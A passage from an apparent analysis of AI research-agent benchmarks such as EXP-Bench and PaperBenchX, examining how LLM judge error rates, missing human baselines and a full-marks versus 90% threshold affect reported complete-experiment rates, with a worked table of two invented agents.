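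The 2025 paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human graders, and it has no baseline scores from people who attempted the same tasks. The abstract of the ICLR version mentions neither. PaperBenchX also lacks both, but Starace and colleagues provided them for PaperBench.

Judge accuracy matters much more for complete experiments than for stage scores. Suppose a judge grades each criterion correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. A perfect attempt at a task with 28 criteria would get full marks only 43% of the time (0.97^28). An attempt that missed one criterion would get full marks about 1.3% of the time. These errors would therefore lower the complete-experiment rate unless there were more than about 40 near misses for every perfect attempt.

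Judges in other benchmarks have been less accurate than that. SA-Bench's judge agreed with a human grader on about 87% of claims. If a judge made independent errors at that rate, a perfect attempt graded on 28 criteria would get full marks only 2% of the time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because disagreements tend to concentrate on borderline cases, and a perfect attempt should have fewer of those. But without an agreement figure for EXP-Bench's judge, we can't rule out that it missed several complete experiments for each one it found.

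o3-mini's execution score still caps its complete-experiment rate at 15%, because that score doesn't depend on the judge. The true rate could exceed 15% only if the execution check often rejected working code.

A human baseline would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the reference solutions. If experienced researchers completed 80% of the tasks, the agents' scores would mostly reflect their own weaknesses, but if researchers completed only 10%, the criteria would be a large part of the problem. An easier test would be to submit the original authors' code with a plan written by another expert and see whether the judge gave full marks.

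### Full marks or 90%

EXP-Bench requires full marks, so an attempt can fail by missing a single criterion. The effect of using PaperBenchX's 90% threshold instead depends on how many attempts are near misses. To illustrate this, the two invented agents below each make ten attempts at tasks with 20 equally weighted criteria.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on each attempt | 20, 19, 19, 18, 16, 14, 12, 9, 5, 0 | 20, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
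| Average score | 66% | 25% |
| Complete at 100% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Complete above 90% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With the lower threshold, Agent X's complete-experiment rate triples and Agent Y's stays the same. Agent X's rate also depends on the exact wording of the rule. Its fourth attempt scored exactly 90%, so it would count under a rule of "at least 90%" but not under PaperBenchX's rule.

EXP-Bench's agents had averages more like Agent Y's. Kon and colleagues don't report the score of each attempt, so we can't recalculate the rate at 90%. But only 3.7% of the checked attempts passed the monitor and had a correct design and conclusion. So even if the judge had accepted every implementation in these attempts, the rate couldn't have exceeded 3.7% without a more lenient rule for design as well.

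A 90% threshold for each stage would often make no difference to the design grade. In the HEAL task, a plan that leaves out one of the seven variables scores 86% and would still fail. Code that misses one of the 14 requirements scores 93% and would pass, even if the missing step is loading the trained model.

Applying the threshold to the total score could be worse. If all 22 HEAL criteria counted equally, an attempt with a perfect plan and code but the wrong conclusion would score 95% and count as complete. A lower threshold therefore works only if the criteria that decide the answer carry enough weight or are compulsory, as the essential criteria are in FrontierPhysics.
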